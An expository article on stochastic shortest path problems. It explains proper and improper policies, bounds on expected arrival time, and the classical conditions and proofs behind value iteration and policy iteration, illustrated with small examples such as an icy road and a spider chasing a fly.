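# Stochastic shortest path problems, proper policies, and what a reward for reaching the goal leaves unspecified

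## The problem of reaching a goal when actions have uncertain results

In a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP problem), an agent tries to reach a goal state at the least expected total cost without being sure where each action will lead. The expected cost is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) mentions applications such as steering a flexible needle through human tissue and guiding a swimming micro-robot through turbulent water. The goal can also be something other than a place. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats training a language model as a goal-reaching problem in which the goal is an answer that an automatic checker accepts.

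If a surgeon's needle bends off course, a list of movements planned in advance no longer works. The surgeon needs a rule that gives a movement for every position the needle might reach. Such rules are the subject of the theory of Markov decision processes, which Guillot and Stauffer trace to work by Richard Bellman and Lloyd Shapley in the 1950s.

### States, policies and costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities and costs. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent is in some state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, incurs a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a random next state. The probability of moving to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The state can include any part of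 the past that still matters, which makes the assumption less restrictive. For example, the needle's state can include its curvature as well as its position. $S$ and $A$ are finite from here on, except where a source allows infinite sets.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the present state, and a stationary policy without randomness is a function that assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to each state. Under other policies, the choice may also depend on the number of steps so far, earlier states or chance.

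Write $g$ for the goal. The arrival time is the random number of steps until the agent first gets there,

$$T = \min\{t \ge 0 : s_t = g\},$$

with $T = \infty$ if it never does. Its expected value has a convenient form, which Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, uses to define his class of acceptable policies: add up, over all $k$, the probability that the agent is still outside the goal after $k$ steps,

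$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Pr(T > k).$$

The total cost of a run is the sum of the costs at each step, $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)$. Much of the literature on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, uses rewards $r_t$ instead and maximises their sum $\sum_t r_t$. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so a cost of 3 is a reward of −3, and the policy with the least expected total cost also has the greatest expected total reward.

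The total cost can be infinite if the agent never reaches the goal, as happens when every step costs 1. A common remedy is to multiply each cost by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, once for every step of delay, so that the total becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)$. The endless run then costs $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is finite. Guillot and Stauffer give the economic reason for discounting, that a euro tomorrow is worth less than a euro today. SSP problems have no discount factor (equivalently, $\gamma = 1$), so a cost counts the same whether it falls on the first step or the thousandth.

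The value function of a policy gives its expected total cost from each starting state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad V^\pi(g) = 0.$$

Splitting the sum into its first term and the rest gives a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^\pi(s) = c(s, \pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

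This is the Bellman equation for the policy $\pi$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the least expected cost that any policy can achieve from $s$, and its Bellman equation has a minimum over actions in place of the policy's choice:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{a \in A}\left[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')\right].$$

A policy that takes a minimising action in every state is greedy with respect to $V^*$. The Bellman equation replaces a search over entire policies with a comparison of actions in each state. Discounting guarantees that the equation has a unique solution and that every greedy policy is optimal, but an undiscounted problem needs other assumptions to guarantee this.

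### The formal problem, and the case without chance

In the current notation of Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, an SSP problem is a tuple $(S, A, p, c, s_{\text{init}}, g)$: states, actions, transition probabilities, costs, a starting state and a goal. The goal is absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there for good once it has arrived, and it is free of cost:

$$p(g \mid g, a) = 1, \qquad c(g, a) = 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a.$$

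The task is to find a policy with the least expected total cost. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991), from which most later work takes its definitions, also requires the path to reach the destination with probability one. A stationary policy that meets this requirement from every state is called proper. Xu and colleagues restrict costs to the range from 0 to 1, while Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow negative costs, which act as rewards. If the cost of a move also depends on the next state, $c(s,a)$ can be defined as the average over the possible next states without changing the expected total.

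The ordinary shortest path problem is the special case in which every action has only one possible result. States are the nodes of a graph, actions are the arcs leaving each node, costs are arc lengths, and a stationary policy picks one outgoing arc at each node. Suppose a traveller at A can drive straight to the goal along a road of length 6, or take a road of length 1 to B and then a road of length 2 to the goal. The Bellman equation gives $V^*(B) = 2$ and $V^*(A) = \min\{6,\ 1 + 2\} = 3$, so the shortest route from A goes through B.

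Now let the road to B be icy, so that each attempt costs 1 but succeeds only with probability $q$; otherwise the car slides back to A. If the traveller keeps trying, the expected cost $v$ from A satisfies

$$v = 1 + q \cdot 2 + (1-q)\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{1}{q} + 2.$$

With $q = 1/2$, the detour costs 4 on average and is still the better choice. With $q = 1/5$, it costs 7 on average, and the long road is better. The detour no longer has a fixed length. Its cost might be 3 for a lucky traveller and 20 for an unlucky one, and the policy is judged by the average.

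Fixed-deadline and discounted problems can both be written as SSP problems. A problem with a deadline of $H$ steps fits the form if the modeller includes the clock in the state and ends every run at step $H$. A discounted problem fits through a construction that Xu and colleagues describe as geometric termination, in which the process continues after each step with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise jumps to the goal. The probability that it is still running at step $t$ is then $\gamma^t$, so the undiscounted expected cost of the new problem equals the discounted cost of the old one. Every policy in the new problem eventually reaches the goal, so the difficulties peculiar to SSP problems don't occur there. They arise when reaching the goal depends on the agent's choices.

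### From pursuit to shortest paths

Eaton and Zadeh formulated the problem in 1962 as one of pursuit, in which a pursuer tries to intercept, in the least expected time, a target that moves at random among finitely many places. As Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis recount it, Eaton and Zadeh treated the positions of the pursuer and the target as a single state. The goal is then the set of states in which the two positions coincide, and this set stays fixed even though the target moves, like a destination on a road map.

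IIT Madras' lecture notes *Stochastic shortest path problems* give a small example in which a spider hunts a fly along a line. At each step the fly jumps one unit left or right, with probability $p$ each way, or stays where it is. The spider jumps towards the fly whenever the distance is more than 1. At distance 1, it can either jump to the fly's current position and catch it if it stays put, or sit still and catch it if it jumps onto the spider. The state is the distance, the goal is distance 0, and every step costs 1, so the expected cost equals the expected time.

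The spider's best choice at distance 1 follows from the Bellman equation. If it always jumps, it misses with probability $2p$ and is again at distance 1, so the expected time to catch the fly is $1/(1-2p)$. If it always sits still, the fly may also escape to distance 2, and solving for the expected times from both distances gives $1/p$ from distance 1. The spider should therefore jump if $p$ is below $1/3$ and sit still if $p$ is above it.

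Eaton and Zadeh also proposed a way to compute the answer, now called value iteration, which Sladký (1968) described in an early Czech account, *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě*. The method starts with a guessed value for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and takes the minimum in each state as the new guess, repeating until the values converge. Sladký pointed out that Eaton and Zadeh had not proved that the search can be confined to stationary policies without randomness, though this seems intuitively clear. Cyrus Derman proved it and also formulated the problem as a linear program.

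Derman's textbook uses the name "first passage problem", after the term in probability theory for the moment when a random process first enters a given state. Peter Whittle studied related problems under the name "transient programming", and Bertsekas notes that some earlier authors called proper policies "transient". In 1991 Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis wrote that "we feel only slightly guilty for introducing the fourth name", which was "stochastic shortest path problem". They also had a mathematical reason for the name. The general theory of undiscounted MDPs at the time required costs to be all nonnegative or all nonpositive, whereas the theory of shortest paths in graphs had always allowed arc costs of both signs, provided that every cycle had a positive total cost. They extended that condition to problems with random outcomes.

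The fourth name stuck, but it refers to more than one problem. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) distinguishes the expectation problem defined above from a percentile problem, in which the agent wants a high enough probability of keeping its path length under a given bound. A risk-averse traveller with a train to catch may prefer the second, because a low average time on the icy road can still leave a high chance of arriving late.

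### Go, Try and Wait

A much smaller problem than the spider's can distinguish the different meanings of "reach the goal". It has one state $s$ outside the goal $g$, where the agent has three actions. Go leads to the goal at the next step. Try leads there with probability $1/2$ and otherwise leaves the agent in $s$. Wait always leaves it in $s$. Versions with only two actions, one to stay and one to leave, are standard examples in the field and appear in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis and in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming, Lecture 17*.

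An agent that takes the same action at every step fares as follows.

| Action at every step | Probability of still being outside after $k \ge 1$ steps | Probability of ever arriving | Expected arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Try | $(1/2)^k$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| Wait | $1$ | $0$ | $\infty$ |

The 2 in the row for Try is the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots$ of the probabilities of still being outside after 0, 1, 2, … steps. No fixed number of steps guarantees that Try succeeds, because any finite run of failures is possible. But an endless run of failures has probability zero, so Try reaches the goal with probability one.

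Suppose that each step outside the goal costs 1. The Bellman equation for $s$ is

$$V^*(s) = \min\{\,1,\ \ 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s),\ \ 1 + V^*(s)\,\},$$

with the terms in the order Go, Try, Wait. Its solution is $V^*(s) = 1$, and at that value the three terms are 1, 1.5 and 2. Go is the unique best action. The 1.5 for Try is lower than the 2 in the table because the two numbers answer different questions: 1.5 is the expected cost of trying once and then behaving optimally, and 2 is the expected cost of trying every time. In the same way, waiting once and then going costs only 2, while waiting forever costs more than any finite amount.

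The agent can also follow policies other than these three. It can toss a fair coin at each step to choose between Go and Wait, which is equivalent to Try. If the coin is biased and comes up Go with probability $q$, the agent arrives after $1/q$ steps on average, and a small enough $q$ makes this average as large as desired. The agent can also wait for a thousand steps and then go. This policy is not stationary, because the agent has to count steps, but it is certain to reach the goal at step 1001.

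Someone who tells an agent to reach the goal would be satisfied with Go and would reject endless waiting. The policies in between are harder to judge. If the instruction means only that the agent should be sure to arrive, then Go, Try and the thousand-step delay all comply, and a reward on arrival, with nothing else counted, does not distinguish them. A penalty for every step does, but the designer must then decide how much a step of delay matters. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) draws the same distinction between two established problems. The SSP problem is to find the way to a target that has the smallest total penalty, given that the agent is certain to reach it. The reachability problem is to maximize the probability of ever reaching the target, however long the path. Both are reasonable readings of "reach the goal", so the question is what an objective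 must contain to express the one its designer intends.

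## Proper and improper policies

A stationary policy is proper if it is sure to reach the goal from every state, and improper otherwise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit the notion to Eaton and Zadeh, but it became standard only after their 1991 paper, according to *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026). Whether a policy is proper depends only on the actions it takes and the transition probabilities, not on costs.

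### Two definitions and why they agree

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis define a proper policy by a limit:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \Pr(s_t = g \mid s_0 = s) = 1 \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

Because the goal is absorbing, an agent is at the goal at time $t$ exactly when $T \le t$, so the limit is the probability of ever reaching it. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) uses the same formula.

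Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, use a condition on a fixed number of steps instead. Let $n$ be the number of states other than the goal. A stationary policy $\pi$ is proper if

$$\rho = \max_{s \ne g} \Pr(s_n \ne g \mid s_0 = s) < 1.$$

This definition requires the agent to have some chance of arriving within $n$ steps from every starting state. In a finite problem, it is equivalent to requiring certain arrival, because a stationary policy gives the agent a new chance every $n$ steps. This holds even if the probability of failing to arrive within $n$ steps is 0.999999.

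To see this, suppose first that $\rho < 1$. After $n$ steps the agent is still outside the goal with probability at most $\rho$. If it is outside, it is in some other state, and its prospects are the same as if it had just started there. Therefore

$$\Pr(T > 2n) = \Pr(T > 2n \mid T > n)\,\Pr(T > n) \le \rho^2,$$

and repeating the argument gives the tail bound

$$\Pr(T > kn) \le \rho^k \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

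The right-hand side tends to zero, so the agent arrives with probability one.

Conversely, suppose that the policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state. Then each state has a path to the goal whose transitions all have positive probability. Removing any loops leaves a path that visits each of the $n$ non-goal states at most once, so it reaches the goal within $n$ steps, and the agent then stays there. The probability of not being in the goal after $n$ steps is therefore below one from every state. Since there are finitely many states, the largest of these probabilities is also below one, so $\rho < 1$.

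Fewer than $n$ steps would not be enough. In a corridor of $n$ rooms with the goal at the end, an agent that moves one room toward the goal per step is certain to arrive, but from the far end it cannot arrive in $n-1$ steps.

The proof contains a third definition, which MIT OpenCourseWare uses. A policy is proper if every state has a path of positive probability to the goal. This is easy to check by marking the goal, then repeatedly marking every state from which the policy can move to a marked state. The policy is proper if every state ends up marked. A proper policy therefore exists exactly when the goal is reachable from every state, because the agent can then choose, in each state, an action with some chance of bringing it one step closer to the goal.

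Whether a policy is proper depends only on which transition probabilities are zero. A policy that keeps repeating an action is proper even if that action reaches the goal only once in a million attempts. Estimates from data may not distinguish such a small probability from zero. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, guarantee that a policy that is proper in the estimated model is also proper in the real one only if the estimation error is small enough. The allowable error shrinks as the policy's expected cost grows relative to the smallest cost of a step.

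### How long a proper policy takes

The tail bound also limits the expected arrival time. In the sum $\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k \ge 0} \Pr(T > k)$, group the terms into blocks of $n$. The terms of the first block are at most 1, those of the second at most $\rho$, those of the third at most $\rho^2$, and so on. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le n\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-\rho}.$$

MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 10* derives the corresponding bound on expected cost, which is the fraction multiplied by the largest cost of a single step. So a proper policy in a finite problem always has finite expected arrival time and expected cost.

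Try succeeds with probability $1/2$ at each step, and there is one state outside the goal, so $n = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$. The tail bound gives $\Pr(T > k) \le (1/2)^k$ and the bound on the mean gives $\mathbb{E}[T] \le 2$. Both are exact. The expected time $m$ also satisfies the Bellman equation $m = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}m$, so $m = 2$. For Wait, $\rho = 1$ and the bound on the mean is infinite, which is correct because Wait never reaches the goal.

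With more states the bound is usually loose. For example, suppose each attempt at the icy road from A to B succeeds with probability $q$, and the drive from B to the goal counts as one step. A traveller at A who always takes the detour reaches the goal within two steps with probability $q$, so $\rho = 1-q$ and the bound is $2/q$. The true expected time is $1/q + 1$. For $q = 1/5$, the bound is 10 steps and the true expected time is 6.

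An exact calculation uses the matrix $P_\pi$ of transition probabilities among the non-goal states. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) describes the "fundamental matrix".

$$N_\pi = (I - P_\pi)^{-1} = I + P_\pi + P_\pi^2 + \dots,$$

whose entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state before arrival. For the icy road, with A before B,

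$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 1/q & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A traveller who starts at A spends an average of $1/q$ steps there and one step at B, so the expected time is $1/q + 1$. Each step costs 1 at A and 2 at B, so the expected cost is $1/q + 2$.

A limit on the mean arrival time also limits how often a run takes much longer than the mean. If the expected arrival time is at most $\tau$ from every state, Markov's inequality implies that the agent is still outside the goal after $2\tau$ steps with probability at most $1/2$, and this bound halves with every further $2\tau$ steps. *Policy Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) uses a lemma of this kind, due to Rosenberg and Mansour, by which the agent arrives within $4\tau \ln(2/\delta)$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. For Try and $\delta = 0.01$, the lemma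 gives 42 steps, although 7 are enough.

### Proper policies as Markov chains

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. A state is recurrent if a process that starts there is certain to return, and transient if it might never return. Bertsekas and Yu point out that a policy is proper if and only if the goal is the only recurrent state.

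This is because a chain visits each transient state only finitely often. If there are finitely many states, the chain must eventually leave the transient ones permanently, and under a proper policy the goal is the only other state. Under an improper policy, there is at least one other group of states that the chain never leaves once it enters. For Wait, this group is the single state $s$. In an ordinary shortest path problem, it is a cycle in the graph. An end component is a group of states where the agent can stay forever by choosing certain actions, even if other actions would let it leave.

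Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, puts this in terms of the eigenvalues of $P_\pi$, none of which is larger than one in absolute value. The states can be sorted into groups within which the chain can move back and forth, and a group has an eigenvalue of absolute value one exactly when the chain can't leave it. The powers $P_\pi^k$, which give the probabilities of being in each non-goal state after $k$ steps, therefore shrink to zero exactly when the policy is proper. The largest eigenvalue also determines how fast the probability of not having reached the goal falls in the long run. It is $1/2$ for Try, $1-q$ for the icy road and 1 for Wait.

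### Success from the start state only

Suppose there is a second state $s'$ from which Go also leads to the goal, and a policy takes Go in $s$ but Wait in $s'$. An agent that starts in $s$ reaches the goal in one step and never visits $s'$. The policy is still improper by the usual definition, because it does not reach the goal from $s'$.

Some authors therefore define a proper policy relative to a starting state. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) requires that the policy be certain to reach the goal only from the initial state. Hansson and Wahlberg call such a policy "proper from an initial state" and also require its expected total cost to be finite.

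The difference is harmless if some policy is proper in the stricter sense. The agent can keep its original actions in every state it might visit from the start and use the proper policy's actions everywhere else. The combined policy is proper and behaves as before from the start state. If the problem contains a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal, then no policy is proper in the stricter sense, but a policy that avoids the dead end can still be certain to reach the goal from the start.

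### Policies that change over time

Certain arrival and a finite expected time go together for stationary policies in finite problems. They can come apart if the policy changes over time. Let the agent in state $s$ toss a coin at each step $t = 1, 2, \dots$, taking Go with probability $1/(t+1)$ and Wait otherwise. The probability that it is still outside the goal after $t$ steps is

$$\Pr(T > t) = \frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}.$$

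This tends to zero, so the agent arrives with probability one. But the expected time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{t+1} = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots = \infty.$$

Half of all runs end at the first step and 99% end within 99 steps, but the rest are so long that the average length is infinite. The agent's chance of reaching the goal at each step shrinks over time, and no single $\rho$ below one bounds the failure probability of every step, so the bound $n/(1-\rho)$ doesn't apply.

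If the probability of Go falls faster, arrival is no longer certain. With $1/(t+1)^2$ in place of $1/(t+1)$, the probability of still being outside after $t$ steps is $(t+2)/(2t+2)$. This tends to $1/2$, so half of all runs never end, even though the agent has some chance of going at every step.

The same thing happens in the blackmailer's dilemma, a standard example. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, a blackmailer demands an amount $u$ between 0 and 1 at each step, and the victim refuses with probability $u^2$, which ends the process. Any constant demand is a proper policy, since the victim eventually refuses. But if the demand at step $k$ is proportional to $1/(k+1)$, the chance of refusal falls so fast that the victim may go on paying forever. So even when every stationary policy is proper, not every policy is certain to end the process.

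Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call only stationary policies proper or improper, so the coin-tossing policies above are neither. Adding the time step to the state makes them stationary, but it also gives the problem infinitely many states.

### Infinitely many states

The step-count definition doesn't apply when there are infinitely many states, because it needs a finite $n$. Even a stationary policy can then reach the goal with probability 1 but have an infinite expected arrival time. One example is the coin-tossing policy with the clock included in the state. Another is a walker on the whole numbers who moves left or right with equal probability. The walker reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite from every other starting point.

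In 2017, Bertsekas therefore defined a policy as proper at a state $x$ if, starting from $x$, both its expected cost and its expected number of steps to the goal are finite. The coin-tossing policy is not proper under this definition, but if waiting and going are both free, it is proper under Hansson and Wahlberg's, which limits the expected cost but not the expected time.

Bertsekas uses the stricter requirement because of what happens when the cost of every step outside the goal rises by a small amount $\delta$. This raises a policy's expected cost by $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. A policy is proper at $x$ exactly when its cost from $x$ stays finite for every positive $\delta$. If a policy is certain to reach the goal but its expected time to do so is infinite, its cost is infinite for any positive $\delta$.

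A policy can have a finite expected time to reach the goal from every state even if those times have no common bound. In an example from Bertsekas, the agent moves from $x$ to $x-1$ at each step, so it reaches the goal from $x$ in exactly $x$ steps. The policy is proper at every $x$, but no single number bounds all the arrival times. Bertsekas calls a policy "uniformly proper" if such a bound exists. Pliska in 1978 and James and Collins in 2006 had required a uniform bound from the start, under the name "transient".

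A policy can be uniformly proper even if each failure takes the agent farther from the goal. In another of Bertsekas's examples, the agent at $x$ jumps to the goal, 0, with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise moves away to $x/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, its distance doubles after every failure, but its arrival time from any starting point has the same distribution as that of Try, with a mean of 2, so the policy is uniformly proper.

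Hansson and Wahlberg give a test that works in infinite state spaces. Find a function $L$ that is never negative and that falls by at least some fixed amount $c > 0$ per step, on average, as long as the agent is outside the goal. Then the agent is certain to arrive, and

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{L(x)}{c}.$$

The function starts at $L(x)$, never goes below zero, and falls by at least $c$ per step on average, so the expected number of steps is at most $L(x)/c$. For the countdown, this bound is exact with $L(x) = x$ and $c = 1$. For the random walker, the distance to 0 doesn't fall on average, and no other function meets these conditions either, because the expected time would then be finite, and it is infinite.

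### Safe, fast and optimal policies

A proper policy need not be safe, because the definition requires only that it be certain to reach the goal. For example, a policy that steers a surgeon's needle is proper if the needle is certain to reach its target, even if it passes through a blood vessel on the way. A high cost for entering the vessel would raise the policy's expected cost, but the policy would still be proper.

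A proper policy need not be fast either. An agent that tosses a biased coin to choose between Go and Wait follows a proper policy, however rarely the coin comes up Go. Long delays can also arise without such small probabilities. Suppose a staircase has 20 steps, and a reckless climber moves up one step with probability $1/2$ and otherwise falls back to the bottom. Reaching the top takes 20 successes in a row, which requires $2^{21} - 2$ attempts on average, or about 2.1 million. This policy is still proper, as is that of a careful climber who never falls and needs only 20 attempts.

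A proper policy can still be very slow, so some researchers use a separate term for speed. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs* (2020) defines the "fast policy" as the one that minimizes expected arrival time from all states simultaneously, and computes it by setting the cost of every step to 1. Its expected time from the worst state is the "diameter" of the problem, which is 20 for the staircase. Tarbouriech and colleagues admit only policies that take at most $\theta$ times the least possible expected time from every state, for a user-chosen $\theta$. Any finite $\theta$ excludes improper policies, and a small one also excludes very slow proper policies. $\theta$ would have to be more than a million to admit the reckless climber, because from the last step below the top the careful climber needs one attempt and the reckless one needs $2^{20}$ on average.

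The proper policy with the lowest expected cost may not be the fastest. If one road takes a single step that costs 1, and another takes ten steps that cost 0.05 each, the slower road costs less, at 0.5 in total. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses separate quantities for the best proper policy's expected cost and its expected time.

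A policy based on nearly correct values may not be proper. Consider a corridor of two rooms in which the agent can step forward or stand still, and every step costs 1. The true values are 1 for the room next to the goal and 2 for the far room. Suppose the agent estimates these as $1 + \varepsilon$ and $2 - \varepsilon$. From the far room, stepping forward appears to cost $2 + \varepsilon$ and standing still appears to cost $3 - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than $1/2$, standing still looks better, so a greedy agent stays in the far room forever. Hansson and Wahlberg prove that when the objective is to minimise expected time, a greedy policy is certain to reach the goal if every estimate is off by less than $1/2$, and that this limit can't be raised.

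Even an optimal policy can be improper. Bertsekas and Yu consider an agent that can stay where it is at cost $a$ or move to the goal at cost $b$. If $a$ is positive, staying forever has infinite cost, so the agent should move. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, staying forever costs nothing and moving costs 1, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Cohen and colleagues note that reaching the goal and minimising cost are essentially the same objective when every step has a positive cost. If some steps have zero cost, they compare their algorithm with the best proper policy, since the best policy overall may never reach the goal.

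## When an optimal policy exists

An agent that can wait without penalty may have no reason to go to the goal. In their 1991 paper, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave conditions that exclude such cases. Under these conditions, an optimal policy exists, at least one optimal policy is proper, and the standard algorithms find one.

### The classical conditions

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that:

- at least one stationary policy is proper;
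- every improper stationary policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state;
- the set of actions in each state is compact, the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action, and the cost of an action is never higher than the limit of the costs of actions that approach it.

The compactness condition guarantees that the minimum in the Bellman equation exists. It matters only if the agent has infinitely many actions, such as all amounts of money between 0 and 1, because any finite set is compact. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points.

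The infinite-cost condition holds if every step outside the goal costs at least $c_{\min} > 0$. If an agent follows an improper policy and starts in a set of non-goal states that the policy never leaves, its total cost after $k$ steps is at least $k\,c_{\min}$, which grows without bound. Eaton and Zadeh had assumed positive costs. The 1991 condition also allows steps with zero or negative cost, as long as every improper policy still has infinite expected total cost from at least one state.

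In an ordinary shortest path problem, the infinite-cost condition means that every cycle outside the goal must have positive length. A driver who earns 3 by carrying a parcel to the next town and pays 4 to drive back loses 1 on each round trip, so repeating the trip forever costs an infinite amount.

Because every improper policy must have infinite cost from at least one state, no policy can keep the agent in a group of states forever at finite cost. Suppose some policy could. It might still satisfy the condition by having infinite cost from a state outside the group. But another policy could take the same actions inside the group and the actions of a proper policy everywhere else. That policy would be improper, yet its cost would be finite from every state, which contradicts the condition.

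### The theorem and its proof

Under these conditions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove four results:

- The optimal value function $V^*$ is the only solution of the Bellman equation with $V(g) = 0$.
- Value iteration converges to $V^*$ from any initial guess.
- A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to $V^*$, and some optimal stationary policy is proper.
- Policy iteration, which repeatedly computes the cost of a policy and then switches to a greedy policy for those costs, leads to an optimal policy if it starts from a proper one.

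The proof is short when there are finitely many actions, and this version comes from MIT OpenCourseWare. For any guess $V$ with $V(g) = 0$, let $\mathcal{B}V$ be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the optimal value, and let $\mathcal{B}_\pi V$ be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for policy $\pi$. Then $\mathcal{B}V = \min_\pi \mathcal{B}_\pi V$.

Both operators are monotone, meaning that a higher guess never gives a lower result. Applying $\mathcal{B}_\pi$ $k$ times gives

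$$\mathcal{B}_\pi^k V = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} P_\pi^m c_\pi + P_\pi^k V,$$

where $c_\pi$ lists the policy's cost in each state. This is the expected cost of following $\pi$ for $k$ steps and then paying $V(s_k)$. If $\pi$ is proper, the final payment vanishes as $k$ grows, because the agent is almost sure to be at the goal by then. So $\mathcal{B}_\pi^k V$ converges to $V^\pi$ from any $V$, and $V^\pi$ is the only solution of $V = \mathcal{B}_\pi V$.

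**A test for proper policies.** If some finite $V$ satisfies $V \ge \mathcal{B}_\pi V$ in every state, then $\pi$ is proper. Monotonicity gives $V \ge \mathcal{B}_\pi^k V$ for every $k$. If $\pi$ were improper, then by the infinite-cost condition the sum of costs in $\mathcal{B}_\pi^k V$ would grow without bound from some state. The remaining term, the expected value of $V$ after $k$ steps, would stay bounded, so $\mathcal{B}_\pi^k V$ would eventually exceed $V$ in that state, a contradiction. With finitely many actions, the proof uses the infinite-cost condition only here.

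**At most one solution.** Suppose $V$ and $V'$ both solve the Bellman equation, and let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be greedy policies for them. Then $V = \mathcal{B}_\pi V$ and $V' = \mathcal{B}_{\pi'} V'$, so both policies are proper by the test, and $V = V^\pi$ and $V' = V^{\pi'}$. Since a minimum over actions is never higher than the result of any particular action,

$$V = \mathcal{B}^k V \le \mathcal{B}_{\pi'}^k V \to V^{\pi'} = V'.$$

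The same argument with the roles exchanged gives $V' \le V$, so the two solutions are equal.

**At least one solution.** Start with a proper policy $\pi_0$ and let $\pi_1$ be greedy with respect to its cost. Then

$$V^{\pi_0} = \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0} V^{\pi_0} \ge \mathcal{B}V^{\pi_0} = \mathcal{B}_{\pi_1} V^{\pi_0}.$$

By the test, $\pi_1$ is proper, and applying $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_1}$ repeatedly shows that $V^{\pi_1} \le V^{\pi_0}$. This is one round of policy iteration. The costs never rise from one round to the next, and there are only finitely many policies, so eventually the costs stop changing. At that point $V^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation, $V^\pi = \mathcal{B}V^\pi$.

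In the icy road example, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $1/2$ and the traveller's initial policy is to take the long road, which costs 6 from A. Trying the icy road once and then falling back on the long road costs $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 5$, so the greedy policy switches to the icy road. Retrying the icy road until an attempt succeeds costs 4, and neither action improves on this, so policy iteration stops. If each attempt succeeds with probability only $1/5$, trying the icy road once before falling back costs $6.2$, so the traveller keeps to the long road.

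**Value iteration converges.** Call the solution $U$ and let $\pi$ be the proper policy that policy iteration found, so that $U = V^\pi$. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trap any initial guess between two others that both converge to $U$. The upper one, $U_\delta$, is the cost of $\pi$ when every step outside the goal costs an extra $\delta$. It satisfies

$$\mathcal{B}U_\delta \le \mathcal{B}_\pi U_\delta = U_\delta - \delta$$

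outside the goal, so value iteration from $U_\delta$ moves down. It can't go below $U$, and its limit solves the Bellman equation, so the limit is $U$. The lower guess is $U - \delta$ outside the goal. Value iteration moves up from there and also converges to $U$. A large enough $\delta$ puts any initial guess between the two, and monotonicity keeps its later values between theirs.

**The solution is the optimal cost.** Any policy that uses rules $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$ at successive steps has expected cost $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}\cdots\mathcal{B}_{\pi_{k-1}}0$ over the first $k$ steps, where $0$ is the guess that every state costs nothing. This is at least $\mathcal{B}^k 0$, which tends to $U$. So no policy, even one that changes over time, costs less than $U$, and $U = V^*$. A policy that is greedy with respect to $V^*$ satisfies $V^* = \mathcal{B}_\pi V^*$, so it is proper by the test, and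 its cost is $V^*$ by uniqueness.

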